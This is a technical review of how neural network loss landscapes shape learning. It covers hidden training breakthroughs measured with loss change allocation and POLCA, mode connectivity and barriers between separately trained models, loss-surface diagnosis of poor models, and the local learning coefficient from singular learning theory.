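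Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, studied the limit in which the number of patterns and the size of the network grow together to infinity. They proved that a network with a very small initialisation of size ρ has, by time t, learned the patterns stronger than about ln(1/ρ)/(2t). This threshold falls continuously, so the separate steps merge into one gradual process.

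They also found an earlier phase that the loss doesn't show. While the weights are still tiny, the combinations of inputs and outputs to which the network responds shift towards the patterns in the data. The loss stays at its initial value and starts to fall much later, when the network's response to those patterns grows. A level loss curve can therefore hide parameter changes that determine what the network will learn next.

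### Saddles in other architectures

Practical networks are not linear. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) showed that the same kind of saddle exists in networks with ReLU neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads. The paper calls each neuron, filter or head a *unit*.

Suppose a network with one ReLU neuron has reached the lowest loss it can. Adding a second neuron whose weights are all zero doesn't change the outputs, and the slope of the loss is still zero in every weight, old and new. But the wider network can usually reach a lower loss, so the narrow network's minimum becomes a saddle for the wide one. A wide network has a series of these saddles, one for each smaller number of neurons.

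Gradient flow can also keep a wide network acting like a narrow one. If two neurons have identical weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical, so they act as a single neuron. When training stays close to weights like these, it approaches the best solution for that number of distinct neurons, slows down near this saddle, and eventually starts using another neuron. In this sense, the network learns simple functions first. A ReLU network, for example, learns functions with more and more kinks.

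Zhang and colleagues found two reasons why units or patterns grow one at a time. In linear networks, stronger patterns in the data grow faster. In simplified attention models without the usual softmax, the cause is the initial weights. Near zero, a unit's size v roughly follows dv/dt = v², which gives the largest unit an increasing advantage. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.009, the larger one reaches 1 at t = 99, when the other is still at 0.083. Under ordinary exponential growth, dv/dt = v, the smaller unit would be at 0.9 when the larger one reached 1.

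In simulations, Zhang and colleagues found results that matched two predictions based on this difference. The first is that adding attention heads should shorten the plateaus, because the largest initial values are then closer together, but adding neurons to a linear network should have little effect. The second is that giving all the patterns equal strength should remove the plateaus between steps in a linear network but only shorten them in the attention model.

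The theory also predicts where steps should be weak or absent. A network with large random initial weights starts far from the regions where it acts like a narrow network. When Zhang and colleagues increased the scale of these weights, the plateaus became shorter, although at intermediate scales the network still learned roughly in order of complexity. Networks with tanh neurons behave like linear networks at first but do not generally go on to approach the next saddle.

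Their analysis of training covers only two-layer networks, though they saw steps in simulations of some deeper ones. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) proves a more limited result about how deep ReLU networks leave the saddle at the origin. In the direction of fastest escape, the weights of each deeper layer are biased towards a single pattern. The largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times the next, which makes it at least twice as large in layer 16. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes a proof for the whole course of training in deeper networks as an open problem. The theory therefore gives a reason to look for hidden steps in a large language model but does not establish that they exist.

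### Dividing a fall in loss among the parameters

One way to look for hidden steps is to split each change in the loss into parts. *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced *loss change allocation*, which assigns part of each change to every parameter. The simplest version multiplies the slope of the loss with respect to a parameter by the change in that parameter. A negative result means the parameter's movement helped reduce the loss.

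At (2, 0), the loss of the model abx has a slope of 0 in a and −2 in b. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore leaves a where it is and moves b to 0.2. LCA assigns 0 to a and −2 × 0.2 = −0.4 to b. All the credit goes to b, even though b could not have reduced the loss if a had been zero. LCA credits parameters for movements that changed the loss, so it can assign 0 to a parameter the model needs.

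The actual change is only −0.32, because the slope in b weakens from −2 to −1.2 during the step. Lan and colleagues corrected for this by also measuring the slopes at the midpoint and the end, and averaging the three with weights of 1, 4 and 1. In the example, the average slope is −1.6, which gives the exact change. If the error was still too large, they divided the step into smaller pieces.

Without the correction, when a parameter overshoots and crosses to the opposite wall of a valley, the slope at the start gives an estimate of a large fall in loss even if the loss ends where it began. For a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the uncorrected estimate of the total fall in loss was nearly 13 times the true value, while the corrected estimate was off by 0.03%. The correction requires computing slopes over the whole training set at every step, so Lan and colleagues used small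 image classifiers.

In that residual network, only 50.7% of the parameters helped in an average step. Across the other networks and optimisers, the figure was between 50% and 58%. A network can therefore improve steadily while almost half of its parameters move the wrong way. Most individual parameters in the residual network also helped about half the time, so the learning did not come from a fixed group.

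Adding up each layer's contributions over the whole run showed, more surprisingly, that the first and last layers of the residual network increased the loss. Freezing the last layer at its random initial values improved both training and test loss over ten runs. Freezing the first layer didn't help, because the other layers then reduced the loss less.

Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer was reacting too late to changes in the others. Momentum of 0.9 makes each update depend on gradients that are nine steps old on average. When they reduced the momentum of the last layer alone, that layer began to lower the loss, and its neighbours eventually began to raise it. This supports their explanation and shows that a layer's contribution depends on how the other layers are training.

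Dividing the loss into parts therefore does not predict what would happen if one part were removed. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) explains why for a method that divides each step among the parts of an optimiser's update. The division holds the actual step fixed, but removing one part changes the step and therefore the slopes along it.

### Dividing it among examples and directions

A skill may depend on many parameters moving together, and may matter for only some examples. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) therefore changed the method to measure movement along chosen directions instead of single parameters, and to treat each example separately. For a language model, each example is one token that the model has to predict. They call their version *projection-oriented loss change allocation* (POLCA).

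One event can look like one contribution or two, depending on the directions along which we measure it. In the model abx, the first gradient step from a = b = 0.1 moves a and b equally, and LCA gives each half the credit. If we instead measure along the direction in which both grow and the direction in which one grows as the other shrinks, the first direction gets all the credit.

POLCA chooses its directions from the Hessian. At the first of a series of checkpoints, it takes the eigenvector with the greatest curvature. At each later checkpoint, it removes the directions it already has and takes the one with the greatest curvature among those that remain. These perpendicular directions form a *basis*. Some of them only reflect oscillation across a valley, so Kangaslahti and colleagues discard any direction along which the average loss rose over the run.

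The method then computes a contribution for each example, direction and pair of successive checkpoints. Let d be the distance the parameters moved along the direction, g the slope of the example's loss in that direction and λ its curvature. The contribution is

gd + ½λd².

For the step from (2, 0), the direction is b, with g = −2, d = 0.2 and λ = 4, so the contribution is −0.4 + 0.08 = −0.32. The second term makes the same correction that Lan and colleagues got from extra slopes.

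Computing λ separately for every example would take too long, so POLCA estimates it from the curvature of the average loss. It multiplies that curvature by the change in the example's slope between the checkpoints, divided by the change in the average slope. If the average curvature is 10 and the example's slope changed twice as much as the average slope, the estimate for that example is 20.

Adding up the contributions over time gives each example a curve along each direction, called its *projected loss*. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues remove the tokens whose projected loss rose, then group the rest by the shape of their curves. They use HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that leaves out examples that fit no group. Because they cluster each direction separately, a token that needs two skills can belong to a different group for each.

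To date a breakthrough in a curve f, they compare the change just after each time t with the change just before it:

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

They say that the largest value marks the start of a breakthrough, but for a falling curve it marks the end. If the loss goes 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, the formula gives −1 at the last 1 and +1 at the first 0, so the lowest value marks the start. The start and end are close together in a sudden drop but can be far apart in a slow one.

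### Carrying in three-digit addition

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried POLCA on a task where they knew which skills to expect. They trained a three-layer transformer with about 9 million parameters to add two three-digit numbers. In 347 + 128 = 475, for example, the model has to carry a 1 into the tens place because 7 + 8 is more than 9. They followed 1,250 sums during training, each with four output digits, and used 50 directions.

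Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely separated the digits by position, because the model learned different positions at different times. It did not separate digits that needed a carry from those that didn't. In the cluster with the most carries, 51.4% of the digits needed one. With random numbers, the tens digit receives a carry 45% of the time and the hundreds digit 49.5% of the time, so 51.4% is only slightly above chance.

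POLCA found both skills. Its first direction separated digit positions, and its second produced a cluster in which 90% of the digits needed a carry. The best cluster across all directions reached 97.3%. The table compares POLCA with other methods and other choices of direction. "Late breakthroughs" are those that the dating formula places after step 1,000, when the average loss has levelled off.

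| Curves used for clustering | Carries in the best cluster | Clusters with late breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Change in loss | 52.4% | 0% |
| LCA for 50 large parameters | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA without the curvature term | 94.8% | 30.7% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |
| POLCA, checkpoints in random order | 85.6% | 30.4% |
| POLCA, random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |

Biderman, Saphra and colleagues say these hidden breakthroughs are visible only when one separates the loss by type of sample. But in this experiment, clustering the losses of individual digits did not reveal any late breakthroughs. Kangaslahti and colleagues found them only after they also split the loss by direction.

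Random directions found carries almost as well as the Hessian directions did, so a cluster full of carries is not evidence that steep directions correspond to skills. But random directions revealed hardly any late breakthroughs, so the Hessian basis seems to be important for finding those. Some of these breakthroughs may have begun before step 1,000, though, because the formula can date them later than they started.

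POLCA also had more chances to find a good cluster, because it had 50 directions to search while the ordinary loss curves gave only one clustering. That alone is unlikely to explain a result of 97.3%, since each cluster had to contain at least 150 digits, and a cluster that large would rarely reach such a high share by chance. A more serious concern is that Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the clustering settings and the type of basis because they worked best on this addition task. A fair test would apply the same settings and type of basis to a new task with known skills.

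### Grammar in Wikipedia text

In their second experiment, they trained a three-layer transformer with about 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tracked its loss on 12,600 tokens. They began with 30 directions and discarded four because the average loss rose along them.

In ordinary text nobody knows the skills in advance, so the researchers had to label the clusters. A program first tagged the part of speech of each token and the three before it. A label counted as simple if, at some position, one or two parts of speech covered at least 70% of the cluster. Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. The researchers then read the ten examples nearest the centre of a cluster and wrote a more specific description.

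One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the projected loss of two clusters moved in opposite ways. One held noun phrases that rename something, like "the capital" in "Paris, the capital, is crowded". The other held phrases with similar grammar that don't rename anything, such as items in a list. The projected curves showed sudden changes while the ordinary loss of the same tokens fell smoothly. Clustering the ordinary loss revealed breakthroughs only very early in training, and only one skill, completing nouns split into several tokens.

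These labels are weaker evidence than the carries because the researchers wrote them after seeing the clusters. A label may also leave out up to 30% of a cluster, and common parts of speech cover many tokens in any sample of English. One could test a label by asking people who haven't seen the cluster to pick out new examples that fit the label, then checking whether the projected loss of those examples drops when the cluster's does.

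### Shared timing and shared mechanisms

POLCA assumes that examples whose losses change together along a direction rely on the same skill. This can fail for the four living things, where the patterns for canary against salmon and oak against rose both have strength 1. The network learns them at exactly the same time, although they concern different items and properties. Splitting the loss by direction doesn't always separate them, because when two eigenvectors of the Hessian have the same curvature, any mixture of them is also an eigenvector, and the software may return a mixture. POLCA could then put birds and trees in one cluster, as if they were a single skill. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that their directions may combine several concepts, and that non-perpendicular directions might separate those concepts better.

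The contributions are also approximate. Slopes and curvature at one checkpoint describe only nearby parameters, and the model may take many training steps between checkpoints. Lan and colleagues checked that their contributions added up to the measured change in loss, but POLCA's may not add up, because 50 directions cover only a tiny part of a space with 9 million dimensions. When projected loss drops suddenly, the actual loss on those examples may not have dropped by the same amount.

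Kangaslahti and colleagues checked their shortcut for the curvature term against a direct calculation for 400 tokens, ten checkpoints and five directions, and found a typical error of 0.145. This error is hard to interpret without knowing the term's usual size. They also concede that the assumption behind the shortcut, that single examples share the eigenvectors of the average loss, is probably wrong. The clustering results are more reassuring, since dropping the term lowered the share of carries only from 97.3% to 94.8%.

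An intervention would give stronger evidence that a direction is responsible for a particular skill. For the addition model, one could take the final parameters and undo their total movement along the carrying direction. If the model then failed on sums with carries but still solved the others, the direction would be necessary for carrying in that model. One would also need to undo movements of the same length along other directions, to check whether any change of that size does similar damage. Finding out how the model computes a carry would still require circuit analysis.

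Both transformers were very small by current standards. On a large model, POLCA would have to find Hessian eigenvectors and save checkpoints often enough not to miss short steps, which would take a lot of compute and storage. Engineers who have only a few checkpoints can start by clustering the ordinary losses of individual examples, which needs no gradients and was enough to find digit positions. They can also track the *local learning coefficient*, a measure of how tightly the data fix the parameters, which can show stages in training. Even if neither method shows a step, the model may still have learned something suddenly. In the addition task, for example, the ordinary losses did not reveal carrying.

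## Paths and barriers between separately trained models

Training the same network twice with different random seeds usually produces two models with different parameters and almost the same loss. Someone who explains only one of them can't tell which parts of its behaviour the data required and which came from chance. Comparing the two models helps, and so does measuring the loss at parameter settings between them, which may show whether the models work in different ways.

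### How much equally good models can differ

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, study all the models that fit the data almost as well as a chosen reference model. They call these models the *Rashomon set*, after a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. For a reference model f₀ and a small tolerance ε, the set contains every model f in a chosen class with

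expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of f₀ + ε.

Their *model reliance* measures how much one model depends on a feature. It is the model's loss after scrambling the feature divided by its loss before, a ratio version of permutation importance. A value of 1 means that scrambling makes no difference, and 2 means that it doubles the loss. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the Rashomon set.

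The bank's loan model shows why the range matters. Its weights of (½, ½) could have come from data in which income and postcode always agree, or from data in which they vary independently. If randomness in the targets adds 0.1 to every model's loss, the model's reliance on postcode is 3.5 with either training set, but the ranges differ greatly. The table uses ε = 0.01 and allows weights between 0 and 1.

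| Training data | Lowest reliance on postcode | Highest reliance on postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income and postcode always agree | 1 | 11 |
| Income and postcode vary independently | 2.6 | 3.9 |

Good models trained on the first set range from ignoring postcode to using nothing else, so this model's reliance on postcode is an accident of its training. With the second training set, every good model relies on postcode to a similar degree.

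The range depends on the class of models as well as the data. Without the limit on the weights, (−1, 2) would also fit the first training set, with a reliance of 41, and the range would have no upper end. Separate ranges can hide trade-offs between features, so *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) records each good model's reliance on all the features together. For the first training set, this would show that a good model can ignore income or postcode but not both. A slightly different dataset can also have a different set of good models. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that this makes existing importance measures for Rashomon sets unstable.

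Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a commercial program that scores people's risk of reoffending for American courts. They couldn't inspect the program, so they built models to predict its scores and measured how much those models relied on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and features that stand in for them were probably not the main factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the models that predicted the scores well relied on those features as much as COMPAS did.

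The range can be computed for linear models and some more flexible ones, but computing it for neural networks was left as an open problem. A practical substitute is to train a network with several seeds and compare the results. If two equally good models differ in how much they rely on a feature, the full range for that feature must be at least as wide as the difference.

### Testing the straight line

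A Rashomon set is a set of functions, so it does not specify where the models' parameters lie on the loss surface. For example, the model abx has only one function with zero loss, f(x) = x, but two separate valleys of parameters produce it.

To find out whether two trained models θ₁ and θ₂ are in the same basin, researchers usually start with the straight line between them. The *loss barrier* is the furthest that the loss rises above a straight-line average of the losses at the two ends:

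B(θ₁, θ₂) = max [L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂)],

where the maximum is over α between 0 and 1. If it is close to zero, the models have *linear mode connectivity*, where "mode" means a trained model with low loss.

For abx, the line from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) crosses the saddle at the origin, so the barrier is 0.5. The line from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) has a barrier of 2.05, although both models lie in the same valley and compute the same function. So a barrier on a straight line does not show that two models behave differently, or even that they lie in different valleys.

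The formula can also miss a barrier. If the loss at five evenly spaced points is 1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 1, it never rises above the ends, so B is zero even though the loss rises by 0.4 between the second and fourth points. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) introduced the *convexity gap* to catch such cases. It is the largest barrier on any part of the line, here 0.4.

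### Finding a curved path

Even when the straight line has a barrier, there may be a way around it. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues showed that curved paths with low loss connect many pairs of separately trained networks. Garipov's method, which Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) describe in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, fixes the two trained models and trains a third set of parameters, φ, to bend the path between them:

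γ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)φ + t²θ₂.

The aim is to minimize the average loss along the curve. One can repeatedly pick a random t, compute the slopes of the loss at γ(t), multiply them by 2t(1 − t) to get the slopes in φ, and take a gradient step. Between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), the highest loss is 2.05 on the straight line and about 0.017 on the curve with φ = (1.3, 0.05).

Every path between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) crosses a = 0 or b = 0, where the loss is ½, so no curve can avoid the barrier. A second hidden neuron would allow a path that avoids it. The model's output becomes (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, with the first neuron starting at (1, 1) and the second at (−1, 0). First, b₁ falls from 1 to 0 while b₂ falls from 0 to −1 at the same rate, which keeps the sum at 1. Once b₁ is zero, a₁ can move from 1 to −1 without changing any output. Then b₁ can fall to −1 while b₂ returns to zero at the same rate.

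Large networks have many spare neurons, which helps explain why curved paths are easy to find. A curved path is therefore weak evidence that two models work alike. Juneja and colleagues connected two text classifiers that used different strategies. The ordinary loss stayed almost constant along the curve, but the loss on sentences designed to expose one of the strategies rose.

### Matching neurons first

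Two networks can also have a barrier between them just because their neurons are in a different order. Suppose a network with two hidden neurons must compute x₁ − x₂. In model A, the first neuron copies x₁ and the second copies x₂, with output weights of 1 and −1. Model B has the same neurons in the opposite order, with output weights of −1 and 1. Averaging their parameters gives output weights of zero, so the average model outputs zero for every input. Swapping B's neurons makes its parameters identical to A's, so the barrier disappears.

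When two networks are trained separately, nobody knows in advance which neurons correspond. One solution, activation matching, is to run both networks on the same inputs, pair the neurons whose activations are most alike, and reorder one network's neurons, along with their connections, to match. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) introduced three matching algorithms in *Git Re-Basin* and found no barrier, after matching, between residual networks trained separately on CIFAR-10. They argue that loss surfaces often have nearly a single basin once one accounts for the order of the neurons, but also give a counterexample.

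The algorithms may miss the best match, so another reordering might remove a barrier that remains. For more than two models, one version of Git Re-Basin matches each model to the average of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may have a high loss. The paper proposes merging eight models in pairs, then merging the four results in pairs, and so on.

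### Text classifiers in separate basins

Juneja and colleagues asked whether barriers separate models that use different strategies. They studied 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained checkpoint and differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the initial weights of the last layer.

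A model can do well at judging whether one sentence follows from another by checking whether the two share the same words. A diagnostic dataset called HANS exposes this shortcut with pairs such as "the doctor thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Juneja and colleagues compared the five best and five worst models on these pairs. Models within each group were linearly connected, but there were barriers between the groups.

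They then measured the convexity gap between every pair of models, using 512 random examples and steps of one tenth along each line, and grouped the models by these gaps. They repeated this with 100 models that detect duplicate questions and 48 models that judge whether a sentence is grammatical. In the table, F1 combines how many of the duplicates a model finds with how often the ones it reports are correct. The grammar score is a correlation between the model's answers and the correct ones.

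| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, ordinary accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Sentence pairs, same words but different meaning | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Duplicate questions, ordinary F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| Duplicate questions, reordered words, F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Grammar, ordinary score | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| Grammar, sentences from other sources | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The first task gives the strongest result. The smaller cluster had 12 models, which mostly treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. The models in the larger cluster were more sensitive to grammar but used a different shortcut. They tended to predict that a sentence implies each of its grammatical parts, as if "if the judge resigned, the actor left" implied "the judge resigned". Even this cluster got only 30.1% of the misleading pairs right, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

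The evidence from the other tasks is less convincing. The two clusters of duplicate-question models differed by only 0.012 on the reordered questions, and the smaller grammar cluster contained a single model.

The clusters also differed in ordinary performance. For duplicate questions, they were 7 standard deviations apart on the ordinary test and 2.4 apart on the reordered questions, so the basins may partly separate better models from worse ones. Juneja and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation for the sentence pairs, because models that avoided the grammatical shortcut tended to have lower ordinary accuracy.

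Measuring the barriers may not have been necessary. The ordinary distance between two models' parameters predicted their strategies about as well as the convexity gap did, whereas sharpness was a poor predictor. Interpolating between all pairs of 100 models and evaluating the results took 114 GPU-hours, while computing distances requires no evaluations. Juneja and colleagues suggest that the distance may arise because the basins keep models apart, but their experiment doesn't establish this.

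They compared the duplicate-question models at three points during fine-tuning. Models near the boundary between the clusters sometimes moved into the larger one, but models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it. Training these central models for longer would therefore probably not have changed their strategy, and an engineer monitoring training might be able to recognise that strategy before the run ends.

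The clusters did not appear in every model tested. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, with slightly different settings. Its fine-tuned copies had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters, and they did much better on the misleading sentence pairs. Training BERT's last layer alone before fine-tuning the rest also removed the strong clustering, and it shrank the barriers.

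Neuron order is unlikely to explain the BERT barriers. All the copies began with the same pretrained neurons, and when Juneja and colleagues ran the Git Re-Basin algorithms, the best match left every neuron in place. But the barriers depend on the data used to measure them. Along the line between two models, one from each group, the ordinary loss peaked in the middle, while the loss on the misleading sentences did not.

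### Planting a false cue

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) controlled the strategies directly. They added a box three pixels wide to CIFAR-10 images, and its position indicated the class. A network trained on these images can classify them by the object or by the box, and tends to use the box because that is easier.

They called two models *mechanistically similar* if changes to the same attributes don't affect their loss. For example, two models that both rely on the object but ignore the box are similar. "Mechanism" has a narrower meaning here than in circuit analysis, because two models can respond the same way to the same changes but compute their answers by different internal steps.

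They then compared a network trained with boxes and one trained without. They easily found curved low-loss paths between the two, but the straight line had a barrier, even after they matched the neurons. They conjectured from this that two good models must be mechanistically dissimilar if every straight line between them has a barrier, allowing for symmetries such as neuron order. They proved this only for a simplified problem and a network with one hidden layer.

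A second experiment tested whether fine-tuning on images without boxes would stop a network from relying on the boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network ignored the box. A barrier also appeared when every image in the original training set had a box. Such a network had learned nothing about the objects, so it had to find a new way to classify images without boxes.

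Lubana and colleagues turned this into a training method, *connectivity-based fine-tuning* (CBFT). It adds two terms to the usual loss on the box-free images. The first creates a barrier by pushing the loss towards 1 at a randomly chosen point on the line between the current and original parameters. The second makes the network's average internal representation of each class the same with and without the box.

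The table shows the accuracy of networks trained with boxes in 60% of the images, then fine-tuned on 2,500 images without boxes. In the last column, the box still indicates the right answer but the picture shows something else, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%.

| Fine-tuning method | No box | Correct box | Box in random place | Correct box, wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
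| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| CBFT | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

An engineer who tested only on images without boxes would think ordinary fine-tuning had worked. CBFT removed almost all reliance on the box in this experiment, but it worked less well on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. When 90% of the original CIFAR-100 images had a cue, the CBFT network still followed the cue for 46% of the pictures that didn't match it.

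CBFT's success fits the conjecture but isn't a clean test of it, because the method's second term directly trains the network to ignore the box. Lubana and colleagues found that both terms were important. The barrier pushes the network away from its old strategy, and the second term selects the new one.

The conjecture works in one direction only, because two models with no barrier between them can still use different strategies. In the bank's first training set, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give the lowest possible loss, as does every point on the line between them, yet one model ignores postcode and the other ignores income. Lubana and colleagues make the same point about linear models in general, and suspect that two strategies need to be about equally complex for there to be no barrier. An engineer who finds no barrier should therefore still test the models on inputs where the strategies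 would give different answers.

Even in the direction that works, the conjecture can be used only after removing the symmetries. The models abx at (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) behave identically, but the barrier between them disappears only after rescaling. Lubana and colleagues corrected for neuron order but not for scale, which they consider unlikely to matter for networks trained in the usual way.

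### From small classifiers to language models

Both studies date from 2022 and used networks that are small by current standards. In a 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues cite work from 2024 showing that different seeds can lead to clusters of generalisation behaviour when a model is close to acquiring an ability. They connect such clusters to separate basins, citing Juneja and colleagues, and to different internal mechanisms, citing a 2025 study. This supports a connection between basins and behaviour, but it does not establish that a barrier test would reveal a large language model's strategy.

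The dependence on data is likely to matter more for language models because they have so many abilities. For example, testing only mathematics would not have revealed the collapse in safety along the line from Qwen2.5-7B to the copy that Chen, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful requests.

### Diagnosing a poor model

Barriers may also help to explain why a model performs badly. Yang and colleagues trained thousands of networks, varying the model size, the amount and quality of the data, and settings such as batch size that control the noise in training. They measured the curvature around each network and the connectivity between networks trained in the same way with different seeds. Their connectivity measure is

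average loss at the two ends − loss at the point on the curve that differs most from that average.

In most experiments, the loss was the percentage of training errors. If both ends have an error of 5% and the curve rises to 12%, the result is 5 − 12 = −7, which indicates a barrier. If both ends have an error of 40% and the curve falls to 25%, the result is 40 − 25 = +15, which means that training stopped before reaching a good solution. A result near zero means that the models are well connected.

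Combining this with curvature gives four types of loss surface. The last column is an interpretation of their experiments with residual networks on CIFAR-10.

| Curvature | Connectivity | Training loss | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Negative | High | Model too small and training too noisy |
| Sharp | Positive | High | Training too noisy, for example because of small batches |
| Flat | Negative | Low | Model too small or labels unreliable |
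| Flat | Near zero | Low | Possibly none; compare the models' outputs |

In the last type, Yang and colleagues also measured how similar the separately trained models' outputs were, using *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which ignores rotations and overall scale. Test accuracy was highest when the surface was flat and well connected and the models produced similar outputs.

Each measure can be misleading on its own. Adding more training data improved test accuracy, but it also increased the curvature and made connectivity worse. Only CKA changed in the direction the better accuracy would suggest. Making the labels less reliable hardly changed the curvature but reduced both connectivity and CKA. Larger models had better connectivity, although on a German-to-English translation task it stayed poor even in the largest transformers tested. The advice to train until the loss reaches zero also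 failed in some cases, such as when the network was narrow and 10% of the labels were random, where stopping with a higher loss at a sharper point gave better test accuracy.

In *MD tree*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned these findings into an automatic diagnosis. Their decision tree first checks the training error, then connectivity, and finally sharpness or similarity. The order is fixed, but the tree learns the thresholds from example models whose faults are known.

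Each example's label is its main fault, meaning the setting whose change could reduce the validation error the most. For example, if a network has an error of 24%, and the best batch size would reduce it to 20% while the best model size would reduce it to 15%, the main fault is the model size. The table compares MD tree with an ordinary decision tree that uses only training and validation results.

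| Question | Example models | MD tree | Ordinary tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the batch size too large or too small? | 96 | 87.7% | about 73% |
| Is the model size or the batch size the bigger problem? | 160 | 74.1% | about 56% |

With only 12 examples, accuracy on the first question was 76.6%. The highest accuracy on the second question in any of the main tests was 79.6%. Small example models can help diagnose larger ones. When every example had fewer than 10,000 parameters, MD tree's accuracy on the first question was 82.6% on a test set that included networks with up to 44.7 million parameters.

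These figures come from a favourable setting. In the main test, which Zhou and colleagues describe as transfer to another dataset, the second dataset is CIFAR-10 with 10% of its labels changed, and both collections consist of residual networks. The team also tried vision transformers and other changes, but the accuracies in the table don't apply to language models.

*LossLens* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that maps separately trained models, placing similar models close together and showing how well low-loss paths connect them. The user can select a model to see its curvature, a slice of the loss surface around it and a merge tree, and then makes the diagnosis themselves. The paper demonstrates the program in two case studies, one on a residual network and one on a physics-informed network. Two case studies can't show how often users would reach the right diagnosis.

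An engineer with a single downloaded model can measure its sharpness if the training data are available, but can't measure its connectivity without a second model trained in the same way. If the network is small, training the second model takes little compute, but so does trying a different batch size or a larger network, which tests the suspected fault directly. The diagnosis is more useful for a developer who already has several runs and can do only one more.

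## Measuring how tightly the data fix the parameters

A barrier test needs at least two trained models, whereas the *local learning coefficient* (LLC) describes the loss surface around a single model. It measures how tightly the data constrain that model's parameters. The LLC comes from *singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

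### Where curvature stops being informative

The Hessian describes the loss well near an isolated minimum, but in most networks the minima form curves or surfaces. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) object to the usual summaries of the Hessian in such cases. The sharpness and the trace ignore the flat directions, and the number of zero eigenvalues doesn't distinguish directions in which the loss rises like t⁴ from those in which it is constant.

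Much of classical statistics assumes that models are *regular*, meaning that different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher information is positive in every direction. The loss of a regular model is bowl-shaped near its best parameters, and every parameter adds the same amount to the model's complexity. The bank's loan model is regular when income and postcode vary independently. The model abx is not regular, because (a, b) = (1, 1) and (a, b) = (10, 0.1) give the same predictions. Statisticians call such models *singular*, and neural networks are singular too.

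### Counting the low-loss parameters

Singular learning theory uses volume instead of curvature. It measures how quickly the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε does. With one parameter w, the volume is the width of an interval. If the loss is w² and ε = 0.0001, w can lie anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01, so the width is 0.02. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 0.2 for the same ε.

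| Loss | Width at ε = 0.0001 | Width at ε = 0.000001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.02 | 0.002 | 1/2 |
| 100w² | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.2 | 0.063 | 1/4 |

Reducing ε by a factor of 100 divides the first two widths by 10 and the third by about 3.2. The first two widths are therefore proportional to ε^(1/2) and the third to ε^(1/4), and these exponents are the LLCs. The second row shows that the LLC does not depend on steepness, since 100w² has a hundred times the curvature of w² but the same exponent.

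Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it in general by

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where V(ε) is the volume of nearby parameters with loss within ε of the minimum, c is a constant and λ is the LLC. The whole number m is often 1, and the logarithm then disappears. A lower λ means that the parameters have more freedom. One can also read λ as a number of bits, because each halving of the permitted loss requires about λ more bits to specify where the parameters are.

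For the model abx, the low-loss parameters form a thin strip along the curve ab = 1. At (1, 1), the strip is 0.02 wide when ε = 0.0001. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 makes the strip ten times narrower but hardly changes its length, so λ is 1/2. If the data fixed both parameters, λ would be 1. At (10, 0.1), the strip is 0.0028 wide, but it narrows at the same rate, so λ is again 1/2. Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, reversible change of coordinates can alter λ, so the objection that Dinh and colleagues raised against sharpness does not apply to the LLC.

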